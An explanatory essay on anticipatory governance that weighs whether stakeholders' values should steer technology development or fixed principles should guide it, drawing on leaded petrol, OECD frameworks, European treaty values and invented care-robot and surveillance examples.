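# Should stakeholders' values shape how a technology is developed? The debate in anticipatory governance

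## Anticipatory governance and the place of values in it

Anticipatory governance aims to manage new technologies early, before money, habit and infrastructure have fixed their course. Its advocates want societies to explore several possible futures for a technology, ask the people it would affect what they think of those futures, and report the answers to the researchers and engineers who are still building it. The approach took shape in the United States in the 2000s around nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) lists later attempts in climate policy, self-driving cars and solar geoengineering, though for technologies like the last two the organisers mostly built only the part that consults the public. The main dispute about the approach is whether people's values should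 determine what engineers build or only inform those who make the decisions.

The usual definition of anticipatory governance comes from David Guston, the political scientist who directed the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University. His *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) describes it as a "broad-based capacity extended through society" to act on many kinds of input and manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". Legislators, laboratories, museums and citizens would each hold some of this capacity.

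Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, traces "anticipation" to Latin roots that mean taking hold of something beforehand, and treats it as a kind of readiness rather than prediction. In an anticipatory exercise, people debate several plausible futures instead of planning for the most likely one, as a forecaster would. Governance covers more than government. Guston lists many measures that fall between going ahead with a technology and banning it, the two options that public debate tends to offer. They include licences, liability rules, patents, treaties, technical standards, codes of conduct, protest, and the decisions that scientists make at the bench. Together, such choices about funding, design, testing and use make up a technology's development trajectory, its path from idea to everyday object.

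*Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) sets out the three capacities that the approach tries to build: foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight means exploring possible futures. The Arizona centre ran a scenario workshop with a laboratory that was designing a table-top device to detect disease before symptoms appear from small samples of blood, urine or saliva, and the researchers changed the focus of their work afterwards. Engagement means involving the public. In spring 2008 the centre held a National Citizens' Technology Forum at six sites across the country, where lay people deliberated about using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. Integration means bringing the results into research and development. The centre trained ten doctoral students to work inside laboratories in North America, Western Europe and East Asia, for a total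 of twenty studies, and Guston reports that the host scientists became more reflective and altered some of their practices. These examples illustrate the three capacities, but they are weaker evidence of their value because they come from an insider describing the centre's own programmes.

Foresight, engagement and integration depend on one another. Citizens cannot deliberate about a technology that barely exists unless someone describes the futures it might lead to, and a social scientist in a laboratory cannot pass on the public's values unless someone has asked the public about them. Values therefore enter through engagement and reach the engineers through integration. The people consulted are usually called stakeholders, a term that covers anyone who affects a technology's development or feels its effects, including people who never use it.

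### The Collingridge dilemma

The phrase "while such management is still possible" alludes to a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, change has become slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling find in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on responsible innovation cite this dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's thought.

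Leaded petrol illustrates both halves of the problem and shows where the textbook version is too simple. In the early 1920s General Motors had a new engine that knocked because the fuel ignited too soon. The company's chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, found that tetraethyl lead cured the knocking. Needleman and Gee recount what followed in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang over busy streets. Asked about the risk, Midgley replied that the company had considered it seriously, although "no actual experimental data has been taken", and that he expected the average street to have too little lead to detect. Within two years a dozen or so workers had died making the additive. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the wider public would be poisoned so gradually that leaded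 petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed.

Henderson's warning about leaded petrol proved roughly right. For several decades, industry or scientists it paid did almost all the research on the fuel's health effects. Independent scientists did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that people carried hundreds of times more lead in their bodies than before the industrial revolution. Even when the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed a health-based limit in 1972, few published studies supported it and few scientists would back it in public, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. At its peak in the mid-1970s, leaded petrol was putting about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year into the air in the United States and Europe. Virtually every country was using it in the 1970s and 1980s, according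 to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. Collingridge called this condition entrenchment, meaning that other technologies and habits come to depend on the first one, so that changing it means changing them too. Needleman and Gee put the gap between Henderson's warning and the phase-outs in America and Europe at 50 to 70 years.

But qualified people described the harm at the start, and an alcohol additive that experts judged cleaner worked just as well. In 1925 there was no proof strong enough to stop a profitable product, and no independent researcher had the funding to look for it. (Henderson lost a long-standing contract with the federal Bureau of Mines after declining to join its company-funded study.) Learning about a technology's harms therefore takes research as well as time. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) makes a similar point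 more abstractly, showing that the dilemma rests on assumptions about power as well as about time and knowledge. Henderson and General Motors also disagreed about values. Henderson held that so poisonous a substance should stay off the market until someone had proved it safe for the public, while General Motors was content to sell it without data. They disagreed partly about how much lead would end up in the street and partly about who should bear the risk of being wrong.

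As Genus and Stirling explain, Collingridge took error to be unavoidable and recommended technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and repair cheaply, rather than greater efforts at foresight. He was wary of projects with long lead times, very large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations, because these features make mistakes hard to reverse. Anticipatory governance shares the aim of keeping options open but puts more trust in exploring possible futures. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, among others, has questioned that trust.

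### From expert assessment to responsible innovation

Earlier attempts to manage technology differed mainly in whom they included. The US Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act in 1972, and its Office of Technology Assessment opened a couple of years later. Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, meant to inform decisions. In this first form, specialists carried out the studies and legislators read the results, while everyone else was considered mainly as someone the technology might affect. Participatory technology assessment gave some of those people a part in the assessment. In the Danish consensus conference, the model for the American forum of 2008, lay citizens deliberate about a technology and report their judgement to decision-makers.

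Constructive technology assessment, which Dutch scholars developed from the mid-1980s, moved assessment from parliament into the design process. Assessors tried to influence a product while firms were still designing it, rather than report on it once it was finished. They involved firms, regulators and researchers, as well as outsiders who could lend or withhold credibility, such as insurers and campaign groups. Ordinary citizens were much less involved, and Genus and Stirling judge that citizens' perspectives could look like a secondary or even "tertiary" consideration.

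In 2002 Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed real-time technology assessment, which made assessment part of the research process. Social scientists would track where a field was heading, survey scientists and the public, and discuss the findings with researchers while experiments were still running. Bench scientists, who had mostly been subjects of assessment, would now take part in it. The Arizona centre adopted real-time assessment as its working method after a 2003 law on nanotechnology required regular public input and required that societal concerns be integrated into research. The National Science Foundation, a federal funding agency, gave the centre $6.2 million for its first five years.

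This method served a larger vision, anticipatory governance, which in principle included the whole of society. Guston thought the term meant nearly the same as the "anticipatory democracy" that Alvin Toffler had called for in *Future Shock*. Stilgoe and Guston's *Responsible research and innovation* traces the democratic strand to another source, the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that technology is a form of legislation and so needs something like the public participation that makes legislation legitimate. In practice, the early work depended on volunteers, mostly academic scientists and engineers willing to have a social scientist in the room.

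Under responsible innovation, a framework that Jack Stilgoe and two colleagues set out in 2013, research should be anticipatory, reflexive, inclusive and responsive. The framework is meant to reach beyond volunteers to the institutions that fund and direct research. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council adopted a version of it, and national funders in Norway and the Netherlands started programmes under the same name. European policymakers had practical reasons to be interested. Stilgoe and Guston mention the public rejection of genetically modified crops and a Dutch plan for smart energy meters that failed over privacy concerns. The Dutch planners recognised those concerns too late because they had misjudged how much people cared about what the meters could reveal.

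Genus and Stirling do not see this history as steady progress towards democracy. In their view, the literature on responsible innovation still focuses mostly on scientists, funders, policymakers and firms, and much less on campaign groups and citizens. The range of people invited to take part has grown faster than their influence.

### Expectations and values

When more people take part, there is more disagreement, and it matters whether they disagree about expectations or values. An expectation is a belief about what a technology will or could bring. A value is a standard for judging an outcome good or bad, such as privacy, fairness or the company of one's family. One person may reject a technology because she expects it to do harm, while another rejects it because he objects to a harm that everyone expects.

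An invented example helps separate the two. Suppose a company is developing a robot that helps frail people wash, dress and move about at home. The robot would give Ana, Ben and Cho 5 units of independence each. Each also worries that relatives may visit less once a machine does the caring. To score the robot, each of them takes the benefit and subtracts the harm of losing visits multiplied by the chance of losing them.

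| | Benefit | Chance of fewer visits | Cost of fewer visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 0.8 | 10 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| Ben | 5 | 0.2 | 10 | 5 − 2 = +3 |
| Cho | 5 | 0.8 | 4 | 5 − 3.2 = +1.8 |

Ana and Ben care equally about visits but disagree about the forecast. Evidence could settle that disagreement if someone placed robots in a few hundred homes and counted how often relatives came. If the count confirmed Ana's figure of 0.8, Ben's score would fall to −3 and he would join her. Opinion would then shift from two to one in favour of the robot to two to one against it, although nobody's values had changed.

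Ana and Cho, by contrast, already agree on the forecast. They differ in a value preference, the priority a person gives one value over another when the two conflict. Ana puts family visits above independence (10 against 5), and Cho puts them slightly below (4 against 5). Counting visits cannot show that either ranking is mistaken. Ana would accept the robot if the chance of losing visits fell below one half, while Cho would accept it even if the loss were certain, since 5 − 4 still leaves 1. If a company responded to their disagreement with another study of visiting habits, the results might change Ana's mind about the robot, but she and Cho would still rank the two values differently.

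The separation is less tidy outside an invented example. Guston (2011), in *Anticipatory Governance*, quotes a warning that too sharp a line between scientific and social plausibility splits "hard" facts from human values and cuts science off from its social setting. The warning has some merit, because somebody had to decide to forecast family visits, and a person more worried about dignity or care workers' jobs would have drawn up a different table. Values therefore affect what gets forecast before anyone estimates a probability. Still, once the question is fixed, estimates of 0.8 and 0.2 for how often visits will fall off cannot both be right, though two people can honestly rate what visits mean to them at 10 and 4.

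The Collingridge dilemma also affects the two columns differently. Settling the dispute between Ana and Ben requires evidence from homes with robots, and a trial of a few hundred homes may miss effects that appear only after a million families have rearranged their lives. By then the robot may be as hard to withdraw as leaded petrol was. Ana and Cho can state their priorities before the company has built anything, though living with the robot might change those priorities.

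The definition of anticipatory governance includes acting on a variety of inputs, but it leaves open whether inputs such as these scores are instructions or only advice. Verma and Williams distinguish three purposes of the practice: to reduce risk, to create more democratic futures, and to question the visions of the future that already drive a technology. For a manager who wants to reduce risk, Ana's −3 is a warning that the product might fail. To someone who wants a more democratic future, it looks more like a vote, and to someone who questions existing visions, it is a reason to ask who decided that care at home should come from a machine. It therefore remains open whether judgements like these should direct the development of a technology or only inform the people who direct it. If they should direct it, it is also unclear whether to count only the judgements of the three people who would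 live with the robot, or also those of their relatives, the care workers it might replace and the engineers who know what it can do.

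## The case for letting stakeholders' values steer development

People who want stakeholders' values to direct development often take their arguments from disputes over pollution. In 1990 Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, argued that the standard ways of judging environmental risk reflected technocratic values rather than democratic ones. Specialists decided what counted as a danger and how large it was, and everyone else had to accept the result. Fiorino gave three rationales for involving the public. The normative rationale is that people have a right to a say in decisions they must live under. The substantive rationale is that they know things experts miss. The instrumental rationale is that decisions made with them earn more trust and last longer.

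Advocates tend to use all three rationales at once. *Understanding Risk*, a report from the US National Academies, credits public deliberation with all of these benefits in a single sentence. But the rationales start from different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken another.

### Three reasons to give people a say

The normative rationale is that people who must obey a rule deserve a share in making it, and that a technology can bind people much as a rule does. Some technologies affect people who have no way to decline them. In 1950, people in American cities breathed lead from petrol whether or not they owned a car, and solar geoengineering would change the climate even for people who had never heard of it. The normative case is strong for technologies like these, but weak for a new kind of tennis racket, which people can decline to buy, as they can most products.

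In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), Fiorino placed the demand for a say in a longer American history. He borrowed political scientist Theodore Lowi's idea of a repeating cycle in which the government acquires new powers, people question its authority, and then they press for wider representation. Federal regulation of commerce, which began in 1887, fed the Populist and Progressive movements, and the direct election of senators followed. By the 1980s, power was growing fastest in agencies that settled technical questions, where ordinary voters had little influence. Fiorino called this a "participatory dilemma" because people expected to affect decisions but the institutions gave them no real means of doing so. He wanted the agencies to treat individuals as citizens rather than subjects.

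Fiorino's best example for the substantive rationale is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Americans worried more about a hazardous waste site in the neighbourhood than about radon at home, although radon was the greater danger, both to each person and in total. In *Technical and Democratic Values in Risk Analysis*, Fiorino (1989) argues that lay people reached this apparently irrational ranking because they used different criteria from experts. They also judged a risk by what it might do to the community, such as disrupting its social fabric, which experts' estimates of expected deaths do not measure.

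The radon example supports only part of the substantive rationale. It shows that lay people bring values that the experts' calculation leaves out, as Dutch householders did when they objected to what smart meters could reveal about them, but not that lay people predict illness well. Consulting a woman who wrongly believes that the waste site is more likely than radon to kill her does not make her belief true.

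The substantive rationale also implies a different choice of participants. Renn and Schweizer (2008), in *Inclusive Risk Governance*, hold that decision-makers can best combine knowledge and values by involving the people able to contribute them. For a robot that helps frail people at home, a dozen well-chosen patients, relatives and care workers might supply nearly everything the engineers had missed. Consulting only this group would not satisfy someone who believes that everyone subject to the robot has a right to be heard.

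The instrumental rationale grew out of Fiorino's experience of deadlock, in which fierce local opposition stalled plans for hazardous waste sites and lawsuits delayed standards for toxic chemicals for years. These cases show that people fight decisions in which they feel they had no part. The rationale also assumes that people fight less once they have had a part, which has less support. Robert Reich, whose essay on public deliberation Fiorino praises, conceded that debate might generate controversy rather than reduce it. Fiorino also reports Dorothy Nelkin's studies of disputes over a nuclear power plant in upstate New York and a new runway at Boston's airport. When experts disagreed, more people joined the fight, and they trusted whichever experts took their side.

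If many careful trials found that consultation did not make technologies better, more trusted or longer-lasting, the substantive and instrumental rationales would both fail. The normative rationale would still hold, because people's right to a say does not depend on the results, just as citizens keep the vote even when they vote badly.

It would be more awkward if consultation raised trust in technologies without improving them. The instrumental rationale would still justify consultation, but it would equally justify a well-staged meeting that changed nothing. General Motors, for example, could have held friendly public meetings about leaded petrol in 1925 and calmed the public somewhat without removing any lead.

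The normative rationale is the strongest of the three, but also the vaguest about how much influence people should have. Having a say could mean a veto over a design, a hearing before an official, or just a vote for the legislators who oversee that official. To argue that stakeholders should steer development, an advocate must also claim that elections and hearings do not reach the choices that matter, because engineers and funders make those choices years before legislators hear of them. Fiorino's participatory dilemma is a version of that claim, and the Collingridge dilemma strengthens it, since elections tend to come late in a technology's development.

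### From imagined futures to design choices

Fiorino complained that writers on public deliberation offered a vision without the institutions to carry it out. Anticipatory governance has a procedure, at least on paper, though every step can fail. Organisers collect several possible futures for a technology, ask participants which they want and why, compare the reasons, and report them to the people developing the technology, who then change their work.

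Experts can draft the futures, or participants can write their own, as they do in scenario-writing studies. Either way, the futures may all share an assumption that nobody thought to question. If every story about the care robot takes place in a home that has one, participants can ask for a gentler or cheaper robot, but not for more paid carers instead. Muiderman (2022), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Sustainable Futures*, found a similar problem in climate and food policy. Organisers invited people to talk about the future and then often fitted their visions into existing policy without questioning the policy itself.

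Next, participants say which future they want and give their reasons. Reich criticised the two usual ways officials learn what the public wants, bargaining between interest groups and calculating net benefits, because both take people's preferences as given. By explaining her reasons to others, a participant can discover that she had misunderstood something, or that she cares about it less than she thought. This step fails when vocal vested interests dominate the discussion, a risk that the OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) warns about. For example, a robot manufacturer can send someone to every meeting, while a man who needs help getting out of bed may be unable to attend any.

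The procedure can do better than a vote because it compares people's reasons. After a trial confirms Ana's forecast, Ana and Ben oppose the robot and Cho supports it. All three still value the independence it offers, but the loss of visits troubles Ana and Ben. Engineers who knew that might build a robot that lifts and washes people but leaves meals to the family. Suppose this version gives 4 units of independence instead of 5 and cuts the chance of fewer visits to 0.3.

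| | Original robot | Robot that leaves meals to relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 − 0.8 × 10 = −3 | 4 − 0.3 × 10 = +1 |
| Ben | 5 − 0.8 × 10 = −3 | 4 − 0.3 × 10 = +1 |
| Cho | 5 − 0.8 × 4 = +1.8 | 4 − 0.3 × 4 = +2.8 |

All three prefer the second robot both to the first and to no robot at all. Neither the vote nor the average score of −1.4 would have suggested building it. The numbers in this example are favorable, though. Often no such design exists, and comparing the reasons only clarifies what the conflict is about. The comparison fails if analysts discard the reasons, for instance by recording both Ana's fear for her family and someone else's complaint about the price as "negative attitudes".

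A report on a consultation with stakeholders has to reach someone who can use it before it goes out of date. An engineer can't design anything from a summary that says participants "raised concerns about isolation". Timing is as much of a problem, because designs keep changing after the meeting. In a May 2026 paper on synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, the OECD found that engagement with stakeholders is "often episodic". If a firm consults people once in the spring and redesigns its prototype in the autumn, it will know little about what they think of the new design.

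Finally, somebody must change the design in response to what stakeholders say. The engineers may agree with the whole report but have no budget for a redesign, or their employer may expect to earn more from the original. A sponsor can pay for a consultation without being obliged to act on the results, whether it is a local hearing or the citizens' forums that NASA sponsored on its asteroid plans. An abstract of an OECD report on innovation policy, reproduced in The Living Library's *Engaging citizens in innovation policy*, lists using citizens' contributions effectively and reaching all groups in society among the main difficulties.

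These weaknesses compound because each step depends on the one before. If each of the five steps had an independent 80 per cent chance of working, the whole procedure would work about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### Responsiveness

The framework of responsible innovation addresses that last step directly. In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) describe its four dimensions, which they developed partly through SPICE, a British climate-engineering project. Anticipation means asking what a line of research might lead to, including unintended effects. Reflexivity means that researchers examine their own assumptions and purposes, such as the belief that loneliness is outside a roboticist's job. Inclusion means involving people from outside the laboratory. Responsiveness is the ability to change direction based on what researchers learn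 from the other three.

Owen (2014), in *Towards a Framework for Responsible Innovation*, describes anticipation, reflexivity and inclusive deliberation as coupled to responsiveness, and says that the purpose of the coupling is to influence the trajectory of innovation. Without responsiveness, a laboratory's staff could write scenarios, reflect on their motives and hold a public meeting, then build the robot they had already planned. The claim that values should steer development therefore depends on responsiveness.

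Owen distinguishes personal, institutional and political responsiveness. An engineer might drop the meal-serving arm from a care robot, a research council might require evidence about family visits as a condition of grants for care robots, and a parliament might change what public insurance pays for. The institutional and political levels matter because an engineer who responds alone may lose the contract to one who does not.

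Researchers who hear an objection, investigate it and explain why they will carry on have responded in some sense, even though they have not done what the objector wanted. A stricter test is whether the technology would have been different if the participants had held different values. If the engineers would have built a different robot had Ana and Ben cared as little about visits as Cho does, the participants' values helped to steer it. Otherwise, the consultation at most informed people, however attentive the engineers were. The test allows for other influences, such as cost and safety, so an advocate of steering need not give participants the final word on everything.

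### Muiderman's four approaches

Some practitioners of anticipatory governance are not trying to pass this test. Muiderman reviewed the research literature and found four approaches, which differ in their view of the future and their aim in thinking about it. Each aim implies a different role for stakeholders.

| Approach | What people do with it | Part for stakeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Probable futures | Plan strategically and reduce risk | Supply information to experts, and receive protection |
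| Plausible futures | Prepare for several outcomes and cope with uncertainty | Help to imagine outcomes and test plans against them |
| Pluralistic futures | Mobilise society and create alternatives together | Say which futures they want and help to bring them about |
| Performative futures | Question how claims about the future affect politics now | Challenge the people who make the claims |

The case for steering belongs mainly to the pluralistic approach to futures. An official who thinks in terms of probable futures would ask Ana how often her daughter visits and use the answer in a forecast. An official who works with pluralistic futures would ask her what good care in old age looks like, and might find that a robot has little part in it. Guston's idea of anticipation as readiness is closer to the plausible futures approach, in which stakeholders' values matter but the aim is to be prepared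 for whatever comes. A person can therefore fully support anticipatory governance and still reject the claim that stakeholders should set the direction.

The performative approach works as a check on the other three. If a company announces that robots will care for most frail people within fifteen years, investors may fund robots and governments may train fewer carers in response, which helps make the forecast come true. Citizens who deliberate about how to live with the robots have already accepted the company's forecast as their starting point.

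Muiderman then studied practice, including twelve exercises in West Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia and Central America. Most practitioners mixed approaches. Their workshops often treated the future as open and contested, but the resulting policies were technocratic, relied on prediction, and aimed mainly to plan and reduce risk. Her cases concern climate and food rather than new devices, and governments may behave differently with a technology that does not yet have its own ministry. Still, the finding counts against advocates who assume that open discussion will produce equally open policy.

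### Values in the OECD framework

The OECD makes the most prominent official case for steering, in a framework that science ministers welcomed in April 2024. "Guiding values" are the first of its five elements, followed by strategic intelligence (which covers foresight and technology assessment), stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. The framework's premise is that "value-driven policy choices can and should shape better outcomes", even as technology seems increasingly autonomous.

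The framework separates foundational values from values specific to a technology. For the foundational values, it starts from those that liberal democracies share, and it mentions human rights, sustainability, equity and safety. Stakeholders then deliberate to decide which of these matter most for a given technology and what they require of it. Ana and Cho could argue over whether a care robot should put independence above family visits, but they could not authorize it to record its owner in the bath and sell the film. Stakeholders rank and interpret the values within limits that governments have already agreed on, so the framework gives them less power than the purest version of the steering claim would.

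A year earlier, in *Emerging technology governance* (2023), the OECD declined to say which values should guide technology. It offered a process for identifying them, reasoning that the values behind a system of governance are not always explicit. Its current guidance page, *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies*, retains that interest in process and holds that shared values should guide development, and that people need to debate them actively and embed them at every stage, "from policy design to deployment". Its reasons for involving affected communities are largely Fiorino's substantive and instrumental ones: they may contribute missing knowledge, widen the way a problem is framed and foster trust. It places much less emphasis on their right to a say.

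The OECD's May 2026 paper on synthetic biology applies the framework to what governments do. It reports that they are making values more explicit and acting on them through ethics advisory bodies, codes of conduct for scientists, research on social implications, and funding criteria that favour work in the public interest. The funding criteria are the most relevant to the steering claim, because a biologist can ignore a code of conduct more easily than a condition on a grant. But the paper also finds that many countries have written the principles into their strategies without fully building them into their policy instruments. The paper is therefore better evidence that governments have accepted the language of values than that values have changed what laboratories make.

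A newer tool follows the same pattern. On 10 November 2026 the World Health Organization and the OECD launched TArGET Health, which turns the general principles into a process for assessing new health technologies. WHO's *Launch of TArGET Health* (2026) lists strengthening stakeholders' capacity to contribute to governance decisions as one of the tool's aims. The OECD says the tool is mainly for policymakers, though researchers, companies and civil society groups can use it too. It may leave stakeholders better prepared to contribute, but policymakers still make the decisions.

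### Whether anyone can steer a technology

The case assumes that a technology can be steered, which sceptics doubt. Computer chips result from thousands of decisions by firms, laboratories and buyers in many countries, none of whom controls the outcome. If one firm holds back because of its stakeholders' values, a rival goes ahead. On this view, a citizens' panel on the future of chips could not change how they develop.

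Advocates reply that funders and firms steer technologies all the time, as General Motors did when it chose lead over alcohol as a fuel additive. Governments now do it openly. According to the OECD's *How economic security is shaping science, technology and industrial policy* (2026), concern for economic security is reshaping policy on AI, semiconductors, critical minerals and data. Governments would not spend money on semiconductors if they thought they had no influence over how the technology develops. In synthetic biology, the OECD lists strategies, public investment, regulation, consultation platforms and advisory bodies among the instruments governments use, and it expects such tools to set a long-term direction and "steer investment".

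The reply refutes the claim that nobody can steer a technology's development, but it does not show that anybody can steer it precisely. A government can pay for chip factories and still not get the chips it wanted. The reply also does not fully answer the objection that a rival will go ahead anyway, since participants in one country can influence only what its own funders and firms develop and what its regulators let in. That influence may not be enough for a technology whose effects would cross borders, such as solar geoengineering.

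Even so, the reply weakens the argument that stakeholders should be left out because technology should develop free of anyone's values. A ministry that wants secure supplies and a company that wants a profit are already acting on their own values, and they have the money or legal authority to put them into effect. A citizens' panel usually has neither, so its values can steer a technology only if someone who controls a budget, a licence or a design agrees to act on them or is required to by law.

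## The case for principles that do not depend on what stakeholders prefer

Some philosophers and lawyers object to stakeholder steering because a citizens' panel could choose badly even with full control of a budget. They argue that we can learn something about people from the future they prefer, but not whether that future is right. They want principles such as privacy and equal treatment to guide development whether or not the people consulted favour them.

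A hypothetical case illustrates the objection. The managers of a housing estate with 1,000 residents propose cameras at every entrance, a log of who comes and goes, and guards who stop anyone whose movements look odd. The drop in burglary would be worth 2 units of security to each of 900 residents. The other 100 belong to an ethnic minority whom the guards would stop several times a month, and each of them would be 5 units worse off even after counting the benefit of less burglary. Everyone accepts these forecasts. At a residents' meeting, the 100 explain what the stops would be like, the others listen, and the estate votes 900 to 100 for the system.

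The consultation worked as it should. Everyone had a say, and the residents' values shaped the result, since the managers would have built something else if the residents had wanted it. Weighing how much people care, as well as how many there are on each side, does not help the minority, because the gains (1,800) exceed the losses (500). Yet many people would think the estate should not install the system. If they are right, they are relying on a standard that did not come from the residents' preferences, perhaps that nobody should have to be stopped on the way home for the sake of a neighbour's security.

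An advocate of steering might reply that a better discussion would have changed the majority's minds. Perhaps, but then the minority's protection depends on how persuasive they were that evening. The advocate could instead give the minority a veto, but would need a reason to protect these 100 people and not 100 people who think the cameras are ugly. Any such reason is a principle about which harms matter. The advocate could also consistently accept the result of the vote for the sake of self-government, though few people would want to defend that position to the 100.

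Almost every public decision leaves someone worse off, so a rule against all such decisions would forbid even the installation of street lamps. The critics therefore have to say which harms count and who has the authority to decide that.

### Procedures that leave the values open

Anticipatory governance and responsible innovation are largely procedural, meaning that they mainly prescribe how to reach a decision and leave open what to decide. Neither settles in advance, for example, whether privacy outranks security. Their advocates expect the values to emerge from deliberation.

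Ruggiu (2018), in *The European Governance of Emerging Technologies*, describes this as treating values as the end of a negotiation, which he contrasts with treating them as the starting point. His example is SPICE, the British climate-engineering project. It used a "stage gate" system, borrowed from business, in which a project must win approval at a series of decision points. The system defined a process but not the values it should serve. Ruggiu presents the two approaches as tendencies and finds them mixed more often than pure.

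Proceduralists have good reasons not to fix values in advance. People in modern societies disagree about religion, family and nature, so an official who fixes the values imposes some citizens' convictions on the rest. A new technology may also raise questions that no existing list of values covers. Ruggiu, who favours fixed principles, grants that people share values more readily when they have negotiated them together.

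A procedure also contains some values, since inclusion and equal standing are moral commitments. Under these commitments, the estate's managers could not hold the meeting while the 100 were at work, but the other 900 could still outvote the 100.

### Values already agreed in the European treaties

René von Schomberg, a philosopher who worked at the European Commission, proposed taking the values from European law. In his view, governments check new products for safety, quality and efficacy, but nobody is formally responsible for asking whether a technology does any good. Governments leave that question to the market and justify public research spending with forecasts of jobs and growth that would be the same whatever the researchers invented.

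Von Schomberg (2013), in *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation*, doubts that scientists and citizens could fill this gap by deliberating about the common good, as some philosophers of technology had suggested. He thinks communities with competing ideas of the good life would not reach a consensus, but argues that Europeans have already agreed on some goals, which he calls "normative anchor points". Article 3 of the Treaty on European Union commits the Union to goals including sustainable development, a competitive social market economy, social justice, equality between women and men, and a high level of environmental protection. Because the treaty already binds the Union, it would not need new guidelines to fund research that serves these goals. It would only need to act consistently with its existing commitments.

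He turns the anchor points into three tests for a product. It must be ethically acceptable, which in Europe means complying with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and EU safety standards. It must be sustainable. It must also be socially desirable, meaning that it serves goals such as quality of life and equality. The housing estate's system would probably fail the first test regardless of the residents' vote, because the Charter protects private life and prohibits discrimination.

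Von Schomberg's evidence comes mostly from projects that neglected a right until it was too late. The Dutch government spent about 300 million euros over 15 years on a national system of electronic patient records, which the senate voted down in 2011 because of unresolved privacy problems. The developers had waited until the technology was mature to address questions such as who owned the data. He also cites the Dutch smart meters, whose readings burglars might have used to work out whether anyone was home.

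These cases show that ignoring privacy is expensive, but not that relying on treaty values works better than consultation. Patients and householders could have raised the same objections if someone had asked them early enough, and von Schomberg himself recommends earlier public engagement as part of the solution. The housing estate is a better test because the two approaches lead to different conclusions there.

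His claim that the treaty goals were "democratically agreed" is also open to challenge. Only Ireland held a referendum on the current treaty, and Irish voters rejected it in 2008 before accepting it the next year. Elsewhere, parliaments ratified it. So although the goals do not depend on what the estate's residents prefer, they still depend on what earlier governments and legislators preferred. A defender can say that the older agreement deserves more trust because the people who made it did not know who would be watching through the cameras and who would be watched. That is a fair argument for EU citizens, but it is much weaker for solar geoengineering, which would affect billions of people who are not party to any European treaty.

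The goals are also hard to use for choosing what to fund. A competitive economy and a clean environment can conflict, and the treaty does not rank them. A funder also cannot always tell which goal a project will serve. Von Schomberg mentions Microsoft's Kinect, a motion sensor for video games that surgeons later adapted for keyhole surgery. A panel that looked for contributions to public health might well have rejected it.

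In 2008 the European Commission issued a voluntary code of conduct for nanotechnology research, based on objectives in the treaties. According to Ruggiu, participants in the consultations complained that its references to ethical principles were vague. They also refused to accept responsibility for future generations, which they took to mean legal liability. *Voluntary measures, participation and fundamental rights in the governance of research* (Gorgoni, 2018) reports that the code largely failed in practice. It may have failed as much because it was voluntary as because of where its values came from.

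### Why believe a claim about a good future?

Mittelstadt, Stahl and Fairweather (2015), in *How to Shape a Better Future?*, raise a different objection, which concerns knowledge more than authority. Suppose someone at a foresight workshop says, "In twenty years, constant monitoring will have destroyed trust between neighbours, and that would be wrong." The sentence combines a forecast nobody can check yet with a moral judgement many would dispute. They argue that foresight studies, technology assessment and the precautionary principle all rely on claims like this without explaining how well supported each one is compared with its rivals, so it is unclear why anyone should accept the conclusions.

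The complaint applies to every method whose result is a list of hopes and fears. If forty people at a workshop predict a loss of trust and ten predict friendlier streets, the organisers can report the split, but the split does not show who is right about the future or about what would be good.

Their remedy draws on discourse ethics, a theory that the German philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel developed. It starts from what people take for granted when they argue in earnest instead of threatening or bargaining. A person who argues makes what Habermas calls validity claims, which others may challenge. She claims that a statement is true, that a rule is right, and that she means what she says. By offering reasons for these claims, she treats her listeners as people whose agreement matters and who may answer back. Delvenne and Parotte, reviewing the theories of democracy behind technology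 assessment, quote a description of this commitment as treating others as "subjects" and not as things to manipulate.

Habermas derives a test for moral rules from these assumptions. Kant had told each person to ask whether she could will her own rule as a law for everyone, whereas Habermas puts the question to all the people concerned. As *Democratic majority principle in trouble?* summarises the test, everyone must be able to accept, without compulsion, the consequences of the rule being generally followed. An actual agreement counts only if the participants were well informed, equal and free from domination.

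On the estate, a rule that let guards stop people for looking out of place would fail this test, because the 100 could not freely accept its consequences. The test does not depend on how many people favour a rule, so a majority of 900 is no better than one of 501. But the test may also give the estate no answer, because if some of the 900 live in fear of burglars, they might be equally unable to accept a rule that forbids the cameras.

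Mittelstadt and his colleagues add a step they call translation, in which someone must put an uncertain claim about a good or bad future into terms that the other stakeholders can understand and weigh alongside other kinds of claims. For the remark about trust between neighbours, this might mean separating the forecast from the judgement, setting out the evidence from estates that already have cameras, and saying who would lose from the change. A resident could then dispute the evidence without denying that trust matters, or the reverse.

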